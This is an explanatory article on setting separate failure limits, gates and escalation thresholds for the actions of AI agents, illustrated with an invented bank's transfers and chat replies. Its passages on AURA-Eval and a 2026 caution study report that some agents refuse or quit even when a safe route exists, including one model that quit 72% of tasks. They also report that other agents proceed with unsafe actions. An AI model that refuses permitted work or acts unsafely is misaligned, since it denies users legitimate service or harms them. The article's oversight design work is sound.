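# Setting different safety thresholds for different actions within one AI agent

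## What it means to give each action its own failure limit

An AI agent is an AI model that acts through software tools as well as producing text. One agent may answer a question, change a customer's address and send a payment in a single conversation, and a mistake does far more harm in some of these tasks than in others. A failure limit is the highest rate of harmful failure, per action or per period, that the people responsible for an agent will accept for one kind of action. Aviation and nuclear regulators have used such limits for decades. For AI agents, it is not yet settled whether the limit should vary by action or how strict each limit should be.

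For example, a bank might run a customer-service agent for its account holders. The agent mostly answers questions about fees and looks up balances, but it can also send money from a customer's account to someone else's. Occasionally, a customer who came to ask about an overdraft writes that they want to die. The bank and its figures are invented.

### Tools, action types and paths

A language model by itself only produces text. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) defines an agent as an AI system with tools that let it take actions, such as running code or sending messages. In each use of a tool, known as a tool call, the model writes the name of a function and its inputs, such as an account number and an amount. The surrounding software then runs the function and returns the result.

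Stein (2026), in *How are AI agents used?*, separates perception tools, which read data such as an account balance, from reasoning tools, which analyse data, and action tools, which change something outside the agent, for example by transferring money. Across 177,436 publicly available tools, Stein found that action tools' share of use rose from 27% in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. Stein estimated use from downloads, so some of those tools may never have run. Most action tools were used for medium-stakes work such as editing files, though financial transactions were a fast-growing exception.

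An action type is a group of agent actions with similar consequences. Transfers are one type and balance lookups are another. Actions that use the same tool can belong to different types. For example, the agent uses the same chat window to answer a question about opening hours and to reply to a suicidal customer, but these are different types because a bad reply to the suicidal customer can do far more harm.

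A path is the sequence of steps an agent takes to reach an outcome, such as reading a message, looking up an account and sending a payment. *Beyond Component Testing* (2026), a paper on validating agents, calls this a "trajectory" and notes that planning, escalation, recovery and stopping may all matter independently of the final answer. Suppose a customer writes on a Tuesday, "pay the landlord on Friday", and the agent overlooks the date and pays at once. The transfer tool works correctly, but the money goes out on the wrong day. A limit on transfers has to count that as a failed transfer, even though the agent's error was in reading the message. Such failures are hard to count in practice. In traffic from its public API, Anthropic could examine only individual tool calls and could not reconstruct how they combined into longer sequences.

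### Three settings that share the name "threshold"

People use the word "threshold" for the failure limit and for two controls that should follow from it. One is the decision threshold, the score or probability at which a gate lets an action run, asks a person or blocks it. A gate is a check, by a person or a program, that an action must pass before it runs. The other control is the permission level, which is whether the agent may act alone. In the glossary of *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a highly autonomous agent decides and executes on its own, while one with low autonomy pauses for approval at frequent checkpoints. Stein points out that an agent's autonomy depends on how someone configures the system rather than on which tools it has.

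*Big Banks Won't Let Outside AI Agents Move Money* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that four American banks, JPMorganChase, Citigroup, Bank of America and Charles Schwab, all said within one week in October 2026 that outside AI agents may not move customers' money, although authorised connectors may still read balances. *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts* (Albu, 2026) adds that Bank of America wants a human to approve money leaving an account. The banks' motives go beyond preventing errors. Albu also mentions that liability for payments an AI authorises is unsettled, and that lenders have warned that agents could shift idle deposits into higher-yielding products. So a bank can set a strict permission level without having judged agents unreliable.

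Where error is the concern, the failure limit should come first. Suppose the invented bank will accept one wrong transfer in 100,000, and testing shows that one in every 1,000 transfers its agent proposes is wrong. Of 100,000 proposed transfers, 100 are then wrong, and the gate may let only one of them through. Its miss rate, the share of harmful actions it lets through, must therefore be 1% or lower. The bank finds the decision threshold that achieves this, and at that setting the gate's false-alarm rate, the share of harmless actions it stops, is 5%. The gate will hold 4,995 sound transfers along with 99 wrong ones, so about one in every fifty transfers that staff review will be wrong.

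If the bank can staff that review and the reviewers catch what they should, the agent may send the remaining transfers alone. If no setting brings the miss rate down to 1%, the bank has to change the permission level, either by having a person approve every transfer or by taking the tool away from the agent. Balance lookups need no gate, because their limit is one error in 200 and the agent errs once in 500.

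*CORA* (Feng, Du and colleagues, 2026) applies this order of reasoning in a safeguard for agents that operate mobile phones. The user chooses a harm budget, say 1%. A guard model gives each proposed tap or keystroke a risk score between 0 and 1, and the system runs the action only if the score is at or below a cut-off. The system sets the cut-off using past actions that people have labelled harmful or harmless. For each possible cut-off, it counts the harmful actions that would have run, adds one, and divides by the size of the set plus one. It then picks the highest cut-off that keeps the result within the budget. With 999 labelled actions and a 1% budget, at most nine harmful ones may score at or below the cut-off. Actions above it go to another model, which recommends asking the user, rethinking or aborting.

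The guarantee holds on average, and only if new actions resemble the labelled ones. Feng and colleagues offer a reweighting for cases where they don't. The formula limits harmful executed actions to 1% of all *proposed* actions, which is a little weaker than their summary that no more than 1% of autonomous actions are harmful. If the gate holds back half the proposals, up to 2% of the actions that run could be harmful within that limit.

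### What an average conceals

An operator who tracks only one success rate for the whole agent can miss a total failure in the part that matters most. Here is a day at the invented bank:

| Action type | Actions | Failures | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine replies and balance lookups | 9,917 | 20 | 99.8% |
| Transfers | 80 | 80 | 0% |
| Replies to customers in crisis | 3 | 0 | 100% |
| All actions | 10,000 | 100 | 99% |

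The agent succeeds 99% of the time even though it gets every transfer wrong. If it had also failed all three customers in crisis, its overall success rate would have dropped to 98.97%, a change too small for anyone watching a dashboard to notice.

Real traffic can be just as lopsided. In a sample of 998,481 tool calls, Anthropic found that only 0.8% appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. An agent with that mix could fail at every irreversible action and still have a 99.2% success rate. The 0.8% figure is rough because Anthropic's own model classified the calls and the sample over-represents work with long runs of calls, such as coding. A bank's mix could be quite different. Anthropic also warns that reassuring averages can obscure the riskiest deployments.

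The single harm budget in *CORA* has this weakness too. If payments make up 0.8% of an agent's steps, every payment could go wrong without exceeding a 1% budget, provided the other steps go well. A competent guard model would score payments as risky and make that outcome unlikely, but the guarantee itself does not rule it out, whereas a separate budget for payments would.

### Which failures count

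The severity of a failure is how much harm it does if nothing stops or reverses it. If the transfer system times out before any money moves, there is no harm and the customer tries again, but if the money reaches a stranger, the customer may never get it back. *AgentDoG 1.5* (2026), a framework for classifying unsafe agent behaviour, lists fourteen ways an agent can fail and, separately, ten kinds of consequence, including financial and psychological harm. One of the fourteen is an incorrect tool parameter. A single wrong digit can lead to an empty search result or a payment to the wrong person, so the type of mistake alone is a poor guide to its severity.

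An agent can also do harm by failing to act. *AgentDoG 1.5* lists inaction alongside unconfirmed or over-privileged action. At the bank, the agent acts wrongly if it makes a payment nobody requested. A gate can cause wrongful inaction by holding up a request to freeze a stolen card, which leaves the card usable.

Training an agent to be cautious can push it toward that error. *AURA-Eval* (2026), which tests how models act when a task carries risk, found that safety-tuned models refused more often than other open-weight models (those anyone can download), even when there was a safe way to do the task. Two models that rarely refused, Llama-3.1-8B-Inst and Qwen3 32B, often went ahead when there was no safe way. *AURA-Eval* nevertheless counts every refusal as safe. That is reasonable for a suspicious file deletion but not for a conversation with a suicidal user, where refusing to engage can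 itself be harmful.

One action type may therefore need two limits. The bank would probably accept many delayed transfers to prevent one misdirected payment. It would be more willing to interrupt for crisis messages, because offering help to a customer who was only venting does much less harm than overlooking one in danger.

### Thresholds for whole models

Most of the thresholds AI companies publish are not failure limits for individual actions. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) distinguishes three kinds. A compute threshold is an amount of training computation, used to identify models that deserve scrutiny. A capability threshold describes something a model can do that calls for extra safeguards. A risk threshold directly limits how likely a harm of a given severity may be. For risk thresholds, the paper draws on older industries. American aviation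 guidance puts failures that would prevent continued safe flight and landing at no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant-year and broadly acceptable below one in a million.

Most safety thresholds in AI are based on a model's capabilities. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI does not deploy a model that reaches the "High" threshold until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks, and a model that reaches the "Critical" threshold needs safeguards even during development. In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* the first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity, which can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Anthropic has a voluntary policy for catastrophic risks from its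 models.

Capability thresholds don't specify how often a bank's agent may send money to the wrong account. A model far below every capability threshold can still misdirect payments frequently, and a model above one may handle them without error. Failure limits are more like risk thresholds, but for one type of action in one deployment. This narrower scope also weakens the main objection to risk thresholds. Koessler and colleagues want risk thresholds to inform decisions without determining them, because estimates of risk from advanced AI are so unreliable. A bank can count misdirected transfers. It will have more trouble measuring failures in crisis replies, because there are few of them and it may never learn their outcomes.

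### Uniform, graded, or strictest for everything

There are three main positions on whether the tolerable failure rate should differ by action type. The simplest is to set a single standard for the whole agent. This avoids arguments about where one action type ends and the next begins, and it suits institutions that approve each system as a whole. Stanford University, for example, places each AI system in one risk tier; a customer onboarding agent falls in a tier that requires human oversight and an annual review. But according to Amazon Web Services guidance, *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows*, uniform oversight either slows routine work severely or lets a high-consequence decision through unchecked.

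AWS recommends grading actions into those that run autonomously, those that trigger a notification and those that wait for approval. Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* similarly ties the strength of monitoring to an action's stakes, its reversibility (how fully and easily someone can undo it) and what the agent's design enables it to do. It classes summarising content as low-stakes and financial transactions as irreversible. Safety engineers already grade protective functions in this way, using safety integrity levels.

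A company can set different failure limits for different actions and still take every harm equally seriously. Koessler and colleagues argue that a common unit, such as expected deaths or dollars lost, lets a company hold different risks to the same level. If a bank accepts the same expected loss from every action, it must require a far lower failure rate for transfers than for answers about opening hours, because a failed transfer can lose far more money. Feng and colleagues consider blanket rules, such as always stopping at payments, inflexible and prefer to judge each action in context. The two approaches can work together, since a gate can score each transfer individually and still be held to a failure limit that applies only to transfers.

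Some would hold everything the agent does to its strictest limit because one model produces all of it. Stein offers support both for this view and for separate limits. The underlying model determines the tendency to misbehave, and the tools determine whether that tendency does damage, which favours controlling the dangerous tools strictly and the others less so. But a fault in a widely used model reaches every agent built on it, and an attacker's instructions can enter through a web page that the agent was only reading. A lenient limit on reading and chatting tolerates errors in the steps that lead up to a transfer.

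Applying a strict limit to every action has drawbacks, including for safety. With a 5% false-alarm rate, a gate on only the invented bank's transfers would stop at most four sound ones a day. The same gate on all 10,000 actions would stop about 500, and the transfers that deserve attention would be mixed in with the rest. Partnership on AI warns that poorly calibrated monitoring can overwhelm the people who rely on it.

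Koessler and colleagues note that the EU AI Act requires the remaining risk of a high-risk system to be acceptable both for each hazard and overall. Separate limits achieve less when the same fault can affect several types of action. If the misreading that causes a bank's agent to give a wrong answer about fees also causes it to send a payment to the wrong person, the errors the bank tolerates in chat will also occur in its transfers.

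## Calculating a tolerable failure rate from harm, volume and the cost of caution

An operator can calculate a tolerable failure rate from the total harm it will accept over a period, the number of times the agent will act in that period, and the average harm of one failure. The calculation is simple, and most of the disagreement is about which figures to use and whether an average is the right thing to limit.

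### From a harm budget to a failure limit

For action type i, let nᵢ be the number of actions a month, sᵢ the average severity of a failure in dollars and pᵢ the failure rate. The agent then fails nᵢ × pᵢ times a month on average, and the expected harm is nᵢ × sᵢ × pᵢ. If the operator will accept at most Hᵢ dollars of harm from that action type, which is its harm budget, the failure limit follows by division:

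pᵢ ≤ Hᵢ / (nᵢ × sᵢ)

A second invented bank is larger than the first. Its agent handles 1,000,000 chats and 20,000 transfers a month. A bad chat reply costs $0.50 on average, mostly in staff time, and a wrong transfer costs $500. The bank will accept $20,000 of harm a month and, for now, splits that equally between the two action types.

| Action type | Actions a month | Harm per failure | Harm budget | Failure limit | Failures allowed |
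|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat replies | 1,000,000 | $0.50 | $10,000 | 2% | 20,000 |
| Transfers | 20,000 | $500 | $10,000 | 0.1% | 20 |

A wrong transfer costs 1,000 times as much as a bad reply, but the chat limit is only 20 times looser because there are fifty times as many chats. With equal volumes, it would be 1,000 times looser, which is 100%, or no limit at all. If chat traffic grew to 20 million a month on the same budget, both limits would be 0.1%. Beyond that point, chat would have the stricter limit, although each bad reply would still cost fifty cents.

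The bank has to decide whether the tolerable failure rate should fall as volume grows. A fixed monthly budget caps total harm, so the tolerable rate halves when volume doubles. A budget per customer keeps the rate the same and lets total harm grow with the business. A regulator worried about total harm would prefer the fixed budget, while an individual customer cares about their own chance of losing money, which isn't lower just because the bank is small.

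An operator can also enforce the budget one action at a time. *Insuring Every Action* (2026) proposes a gate that puts a cautious price on each action and runs it only if the price fits within what is left of a reserve. Otherwise, the gate substitutes a safer action or passes the case on. This prevents overruns, but a transfer that would have gone through on the 3rd of the month might not on the 28th, when less of the reserve may be left.

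### Failures that someone catches or reverses

So far every failure counts at full severity. Suppose that someone notices a misdirected transfer in time with probability d, and that the bank then gets the money back with probability r. Only a fraction 1 − d × r of failures does lasting harm, and the limit becomes:

pᵢ ≤ Hᵢ / (nᵢ × sᵢ × (1 − dᵢ × rᵢ))

If staff notice 80% of wrong transfers in time and recover the money in 75% of those cases, the bank undoes 60% of its failures, and the limit on transfers loosens from 0.1% to 0.25%. (Strictly, the cost of recovering the money should go back into the harm.)

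An operator with no recovery records could start from the default weights in *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026), a paper on insuring agents. The paper rates how irreversible each kind of action is: 0 for reading data, 0.10 for writing to a version-controlled file, 0.80 for sending an email, 0.90 for a committed payment and 1 for a permanent deletion. These ratings are judgements, not measured recovery rates. A deletion with a restore path gets 0.70, which looks high for a company whose backups work, and the paper tells operators to override the defaults in such cases.

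Detection does not reduce the loss from an irreversible action. If r is zero, d drops out of the formula, as when an alert arrives an hour after the money has gone. In *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (2026), the Federal Reserve economists Nagaraj and Lee adapt the formula banks use for expected credit losses. They multiply the probability of a harmful action by its severity and its "blast radius", or how far the harm spreads. They prove that if a reviewer cannot intercept an action before it takes effect, only prevention can bring the worst losses from irreversible harm within a limit. The proof does not cover a bank that holds transfers for approval, because its reviewers can stop a harmful transfer, which lowers the failure rate itself.

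### Dividing one budget at least cost

The even split between chat and transfers was a guess, but under one assumption about costs it is also the cheapest split. Suppose that getting a failure rate down to p costs k × ln(1/p), where ln is the natural logarithm. Each halving of the rate then costs the same amount, whether from 2% to 1% or from 0.2% to 0.1%. The bank wants to spend as little as possible while keeping total harm within a budget B. The standard method, due to Lagrange, is to minimise

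Σ k × ln(1/pᵢ) + λ × (Σ nᵢ × sᵢ × pᵢ − B)

where λ is the amount the bank would save on prevention if it accepted one more dollar of harm. Setting the derivative with respect to pᵢ to zero gives −k/pᵢ + λ × nᵢ × sᵢ = 0, and therefore

nᵢ × sᵢ × pᵢ = k/λ

The right-hand side is the same for every action type, so each type gets an equal share of the harm. With two types and a total of $20,000, each type gets $10,000, which gives the 2% and 0.1% limits in the table.

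Different cost curves give different limits. If transfers are three times as expensive to improve as chat, they should get three quarters of the budget, for limits of 0.15% for transfers and 1% for chat. If cost rises in proportion to 1/p, as the cost of testing roughly does, transfers should get about $16,300, for limits of 0.16% and 0.73%. All three curves are assumptions. Transfers have the stricter limit under each of them, but the chat limit ranges from about 4.5 to 20 times the transfer limit, so it is much safer to rely on which limit is stricter than on the size of the gap.

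Engineers who plan routes for autonomous vehicles have worked on the same problem for years. In *Probabilistic Planning for Continuous Dynamic Systems under Bounded Risk*, Ono, Williams and Blackmore (2014) imagine a passenger in a self-flying aircraft who will accept at most a 0.001% chance of entering a storm or a no-fly zone. Their planner divides that allowance among the separate constraints on the flight. This works because, by Boole's inequality, the chance that at least one of several failures happens is no greater than the sum of their separate chances, even when the failures tend to occur together. *Stochastic Model Predictive Control with Online Risk Allocation and Feedback Gain Selection* (2026) uses the same inequality. Expected dollar losses also add up regardless of how the failures are linked. The bank's sum is therefore still correct when chat and transfers share a model,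 provided each failure rate is right, though sharing a model can make the worst month much worse.

An equal split can still waste some of the allowance. In a simulated vehicle with a total allowance of 3%, *Covariance Steering with Optimal Risk Allocation* (2020) found that dividing it evenly left the true risk of failure far below 3%. Giving more of the allowance to the moments when the vehicle was close to a boundary brought the true risk close to 3%. The bank could similarly move unused allowance from chat replies to transfers. If its chat replies fail only 0.5% of the time, they use $2,500 of their $10,000, and the remaining $7,500 would let the limit on transfers rise to 0.175%. The bank should make that change openly, because a total can hide overspending in one part, as *CENTRY* (2026), a paper on tracking the risk of AI systems, points out.

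### When the agent should act alone

A failure limit applies to thousands of actions together, but a gate checks one transfer at a time. *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (Chow, 1970) gives the classic solution from pattern recognition, an optimal rule for when a machine should decline to classify a pattern because the classification is too uncertain. This is called the reject option, and for an agent it means asking a person instead of acting.

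If e is the probability that a proposed action is wrong, acting alone costs e × (cost of an error) on average. Asking a person who always answers correctly costs a fixed amount. The agent should act alone only if

e < cost of asking / cost of an error

If asking costs $1 and a wrong transfer costs $500, the agent should ask when its estimated chance of error is above 0.2%. In *Act or Escalate?*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) prove that this is the only threshold that minimises expected cost, as long as the agent's estimate of its own accuracy is right. For chat replies, the agent should never ask, because an error costs $0.50 and asking still costs $1.

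The harm from an error also varies within an action type. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, uses credit card payments as an example. Approving a fraudulent payment loses the whole amount, approving a genuine one earns 2% of it, refusing a genuine one costs $20 in annoyance, and refusing a fraudulent one is worth $20. On those figures, the bank should approve a $100 payment if the chance of fraud is below about 15%, but a $10,000 payment only if it is below about 2%, so it can be rational to refuse a large payment that is probably genuine.

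An agent may also be able to refuse. *CATWAY* (2026) derives rules for a robot that can execute an instruction, ask about it or refuse. Under the penalties it uses, if an instruction can only be clear or unsafe, executing is better than asking only when the instruction is more than 18 times as likely to be clear as unsafe.

The decision threshold that minimizes expected cost can still break the failure limit, because the limit is a hard constraint, not a cost to be weighed against others. At a threshold of 0.2%, the transfers that the agent sends alone might be wrong 0.15% of the time. This minimizes the expected cost but breaks the 0.1% limit, so the bank would have to lower the threshold. At 0.1%, those transfers are certain to meet the limit if the probabilities are accurate, but the bank is then paying $1 to avoid an expected loss of as little as 50 cents, as though a wrong transfer cost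 $1,000. Ono and colleagues similarly note that attaching a large penalty to failure in a planner discourages failure but cannot guarantee that its probability stays below a given figure.

### When the person asked is wrong too

Reviewers make mistakes, and how this changes the threshold depends on what the reviewer does. In one arrangement the helper takes over the decision. Shaikh (2026), in *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, analyses a small model that can hand its task to a stronger one which is right with probability q. The small model should carry on alone if

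e < (1 − q) + cost of asking / cost of an error

If the bank's helper is right 99% of the time, the threshold rises from 0.2% to 1.2%.

In an approval gate, the reviewer only stops or passes what the agent proposes. A wrong transfer goes out if the agent errs and the reviewer also misses it. With a miss rate of m, and leaving aside sound transfers that the reviewer stops by mistake, the condition becomes

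e < cost of asking / (cost of an error × (1 − m))

A reviewer who misses half of all wrong transfers raises the threshold to 0.4%.

In both arrangements, worse reviewers mean that the agent should act alone more often. That is correct if the aim is to minimise cost, because a check that catches few errors is not worth $1, but it does not help the bank meet the failure limit. A helper who is wrong 1% of the time cannot bring the error rate on transfers down to 0.1%, so the bank would need a second check, a cap on amounts or an agent that cannot send money at all.

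The threshold also depends on the cost of asking. *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?* (2026) considers a case where a person's answer is right 80% of the time, useless 15% and wrong 5%. A correct repair costs 1 unit and a wrong attempt adds 10. If a question costs 1 unit, the robot should ask whenever it is less than 82% sure of its diagnosis. That threshold falls to 59% at 3 units and 24% at 6, and at 10 units the robot should never ask. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) models agents that can search for an answer before interrupting anyone. The best agent asks immediately when a question costs little, after three failed searches when it costs 8 units, and after six when it costs 60. The bank's $1 may be too low on a busy day, when each question delays the next.

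Experiments can understate how much caution reduces an agent's helpfulness. In *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself*, Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues (2025) told agents built on 12 models to quit a task if they could not rule out harm or needed more information. Safety rose by an average of 0.40 and helpfulness fell by only 0.03, both on scales from 0 to 3. But the 144 simulated tasks were all risky and vaguely worded, so stopping was often right. One model, Claude 4 Sonnet, quit 72% of them, and a bank would soon remove an agent that quit routine transfers at that rate.

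### Agents that misjudge their own accuracy

A threshold of 0.2% works only if someone can tell a 0.1% risk from a 0.5% one. Chow's rule requires exact probabilities. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) says these are impossible to know in practice and that the costs are usually unknown too.

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested eight language models on decisions such as loan approval and content moderation. They compared each model's actual accuracy with the accuracy implied by how often it escalated, and found overconfidence in 66% of 304 comparisons. The models also differed widely in how accurate they had to be before they switched from escalating to acting. GPT-5-mini acted more often than not once it was about 53% likely to be right, while GPT-5-nano did so only at 91%. Telling one small model, Qwen3.5-9B, that an error was four times as bad as escalating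 barely improved its decisions. Training it to work out the expected loss step by step made its decisions almost perfect when it was given its own accuracy. Without that figure, it made the right choice about 84% of the time. The arithmetic is evidently easy to teach, but estimating the agent's own error rate is hard. None of the eight is among today's strongest models, which may estimate their own accuracy better.

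Errors in probability estimates are also a purely statistical reason to use separate thresholds. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's single cut-off is not the best when the estimates contain errors, and proposes a different cut-off for each class. If an agent is overconfident about transfers and underconfident about refunds, a single cut-off will be too lax for transfers and too strict for refunds.

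Rough estimates are sometimes good enough. *Bellman Language Models* (2026) proves that an error in a probability does no harm unless a decision threshold lies between the estimate and the true value. Its example is a failed software test at Mozilla, which may signal a real fault or a random glitch. Treating a real fault as a glitch wastes two hours, undoing a good change wastes one, and asking a person takes fifteen minutes. Asking wastes the least time on average when the chance of a real fault is between 12.5% and 75%, so estimating 30% when the true chance is 50% doesn't change the decision. Transfers need more accurate estimates because their threshold is so close to zero. If the agent puts its risk of error at 0.1% when it is really 0.5%, it will send all 20,000 transfers without asking and cause $50,000 of harm a month, five times the budget for transfers.

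### Severity with a long tail

The bank's figure of $500 for a wrong transfer is an average, and rare, very large losses can dominate an average. Suppose 999 in every 1,000 wrong transfers lose $400 and the other loses $100,000. The mean is almost exactly $500. If the rare loss were $1 million instead, the mean would be about $1,400 and the limit on transfers should be 0.036%, roughly a third of what the bank chose. At 20 failures a month, the bank would need more than four years to see 1,000 failures, and there would still be a better than one-in-three chance that none of them was the large loss.

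Losses can also arrive together. An average of 20 wrong transfers a month could mean none for 99 months and 2,000 in the hundredth, when an update makes the agent misread account numbers. The expected harm is still $10,000 a month, but that one month costs $1 million. Nagaraj and Lee show that where many agents share a model, the average loss in the worst cases stays above a floor no matter how many agents are added.

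Some regulators require the likelihood of an accident to fall faster than its harm rises. Koessler and colleagues cite the Dutch nuclear industry, where an accident that kills ten times as many people must be a hundred times less likely. Making it ten times less likely would be enough to keep expected deaths the same.

A simpler remedy is to cap the loss, which is possible for payments but not for a conversation with a suicidal customer. If the agent cannot send more than $5,000 at once or $50,000 in a day, the bank no longer has to guess how often a million-dollar error would occur. It can also tolerate some uncertainty about the remaining losses. If a wrong transfer costs between $200 and $2,000, the threshold for asking lies between 0.5% and 0.05%. A transfer with a 3% chance of being wrong should go to a person under any threshold in that range, and one with a 0.01% chance should not.

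### Lives, money and the person at greatest risk

Counting a death in the same budget as a wrong transfer requires putting a price on a life. Many people reject that on principle, and those who accept it disagree about the price. Koessler and colleagues reply that companies already make these trade-offs implicitly whenever they release a system. The threshold formula can make the trade-offs explicit. If interrupting an agent costs $1, and the agent acts alone whenever the chance of a fatal mistake is below 0.001%, the threshold implies a price of $100,000 per death. An operator who thinks that figure is far too low can conclude that the threshold is too loose without deciding what the right price is.

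The other reply is to keep lives out of the budget altogether. Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), combines three ways of judging risk in *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001). Equity gives everyone a right to a certain level of protection, utility compares costs with benefits, and technology requires the best available controls. Each fails on its own because utility sets no upper bound on the risk to anyone, equity can lead to vast spending on unrealistic worst cases, and the technology test might require a furniture workshop to be as clean as a medicine factory.

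HSE therefore sets an upper limit that applies almost regardless of the benefits, and weighs costs only for risks below it. The limit is a 1 in 1,000 chance of death a year for workers and 1 in 10,000 for members of the public who have a risk imposed on them. HSE also treats an accident that kills 50 or more people at a major industrial site as intolerable if its chance is greater than 1 in 5,000 a year, a figure based on the risk that ministers accepted from the installations at Canvey Island on the Thames. HSE describes all these numbers as guidelines and says that the individual limits "rarely bite", since risks in most industries are far lower. By analogy, the bank could first set a separate failure limit for crisis replies and then minimise cost only across the action types where money is the main harm.

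A cap for each individual is also useful because an average can conceal a high risk to a few people. The bank's limit allows 20 wrong transfers out of 20,000. If all 20 fall on customers who write in a language the agent handles badly, and those customers make 400 transfers a month, their failure rate is 5%, fifty times the limit, even though the bank as a whole is within it. HSE had the same problem with domestic gas. The average risk of death was about 1 in 1.5 million a year, below the level HSE regards as broadly acceptable, but tenants whose landlords skipped safety checks faced a higher risk. HSE's *HID's approach to ALARP decisions* tells inspectors to consider both the total risk and the risk to hypothetical people in the most exposed position. The bank could likewise cap the failure rate for each identifiable group of customers at, say, 0.3%, though it would have to test the agent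 on each group to check this.

Below the upper limit, British law requires employers to make risks "as low as reasonably practicable", known as ALARP. The test comes from a 1949 Court of Appeal case, *Edwards v. National Coal Board*. The employer must reduce a risk unless the money, time and trouble of doing so would be in "gross disproportion" to it. HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* gives two extreme examples. Spending £1 million to spare five staff bruised knees is grossly disproportionate, but spending the same amount to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people is not.

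Under the test, the bank would treat its failure limit as a ceiling and try to stay well below it. Suppose transfers fail at exactly 0.1%, and a new check costing $4,000 a month would halve that rate. The check would prevent $5,000 of harm, so it passes an ordinary cost-benefit test. A further check costing $5,000 would cut the rate from 0.05% to 0.03% and prevent $2,000 of harm, so it fails the ordinary test. Under ALARP the bank might still have to adopt it, because costs can exceed benefits without being grossly disproportionate to them. The larger the initial risk, the wider the margin by which they can do so.

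HSE has no simple formula for where gross disproportion begins, and Koessler and colleagues report that critics call the principle vague and say it hinders innovation. In practice, HSE settles most cases by comparing an employer's controls with established good practice, but operators of AI agents have much less established practice to draw on.

### The case for one limit

The calculations so far assume that the bank can improve transfers and chat separately. If one model produces both, a better model may improve both at once. In the extreme case where the two failure rates always move together, the single limit is the $20,000 budget divided by the $10.5 million of harm that would follow if every action failed, or 0.19%. On the logarithmic cost curve, reaching 0.19% through one shared effort costs 6.3k, whereas reaching 2% and 0.1% through two separate efforts costs 10.8k. A uniform limit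 is then both cheaper and simpler. The bank would need to measure how closely its real failure rates move together.

Regulators have sometimes merged limits for simplicity alone. Koessler and colleagues describe how American rules for rocket launches once set a separate limit of 30 in a million for each of explosive debris, toxic release and blast. To make licensing easier, the Federal Aviation Administration replaced these with a combined limit of 100 in a million. This barely changed the total, but a single hazard may now account for nearly all of it.

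Setting separate limits also creates more ways to manipulate them. Koessler and colleagues warn that any numerical limit on risk gives people an incentive to underestimate it, and the harm-budget formula needs a severity estimate for every action type. The bank could also loosen a limit by redefining the categories. If it splits transfers into domestic and foreign and again gives each type an equal share of the budget, transfers as a whole receive two thirds of it, and their limit rises from 0.1% to 0.13% without any change in the agent. The split is legitimate only if improving the two kinds of transfer takes separate work. Settling the categories before anyone estimates the risks would remove much of the temptation, and Koessler and colleagues suggest having outside assessors make the estimates.

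The argument for a uniform limit applies to the model's quality, not to the gates around it, because the burden of asking a person about a chat reply would still outweigh the benefit.

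## How safety integrity levels set targets for software functions

Engineers who protect chemical plants and railways already set a separate target for each safeguard, even when several safeguards belong to one system. Many follow IEC 61508, a standard that the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) first published between 1998 and 2000. It gives each protective function one of four safety integrity levels (SILs), of which SIL 4 is the strictest. An operator can easily use the standard's arithmetic to set targets for the gates around an AI agent. The standard's rules on keeping functions separate are much harder to meet, because one model produces everything the agent does.

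### From a hazard to a target

Ladkin (2024), in *Difference between software reliability and astrology*, a post to a safety engineers' mailing list, uses the example of a pressure vessel full of reacting chemicals. The analyst first identifies the hazard that pressure will rise until the vessel bursts. The analyst then estimates how often that would happen without a safeguard and how much harm it would do, and compares this risk with a tolerable one. Ladkin points out that, under the standard, society decides what is tolerable and engineers take the answer as given.

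If the risk is too high, the designers can change the vessel. Otherwise they assign the gap between the two risks to a safety function, an extra action meant to reduce the risk. For the vessel, this could be opening a valve to release the excess into a containment tank. The designers specify what the function must do (open the valve at a certain pressure) and how dependably it must do it (the SIL). Only dangerous failures count towards the SIL, as Redmill stresses in *Understanding the Use, Misuse and Abuse of Safety Integrity Levels*. A valve that sticks shut has failed dangerously, while one that opens too early may only interrupt production.

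IEC 61508 has two tables of targets. The first covers functions needed no more than once a year, such as opening a relief valve, and limits the probability that the function fails when needed. The second covers functions used more often or continuously, such as train signalling, and limits dangerous failures per hour.

| Level | Needed at most once a year: probability of failing when needed | Risk reduction factor | Needed more often or continuously: dangerous failures per hour |
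|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 0.1 to 0.01 | 10 to 100 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1 million |
| SIL 2 | 0.01 to 0.001 | 100 to 1,000 | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 10 million |
| SIL 3 | 0.001 to 0.0001 | 1,000 to 10,000 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 100 million |
| SIL 4 | 0.0001 to 0.00001 | 10,000 to 100,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 1 billion |

The risk reduction factor is the number by which a safeguard divides the frequency of harm. It equals one over the probability that the safeguard fails when needed, so a valve that fails one time in 50 has a factor of 50. The two sets of targets are consistent. A year has roughly 10,000 hours, so a function that the plant needs once a year and that fails one time in ten fails about once in 100,000 hours.

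### A layer-of-protection calculation

Most plants have several safeguards against the same accident. Layer of protection analysis (LOPA) credits each safeguard with the risk it removes and assigns any further reduction needed to a new safety function. *Applying the Latest Standard for Functional Safety* (Foord, Gulland and colleagues, 2004) described LOPA as relatively new to Europe, but large industrial plants now use it more than any other method. The IEC's guidance for the chemical and oil industries, *Functional safety* (2003), includes a table of typical failure probabilities for these safeguards.

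Suppose that a reactor's cooling control fails once in ten years, and that the vessel would then burst and probably kill a worker. There are two layers of protection. An alarm prompts an operator to shut the reactor down, which fails one time in ten, and a relief valve fails one time in 100. These figures are invented, like the bank's. The expected frequency of a burst is

0.1 a year × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.0001 a year

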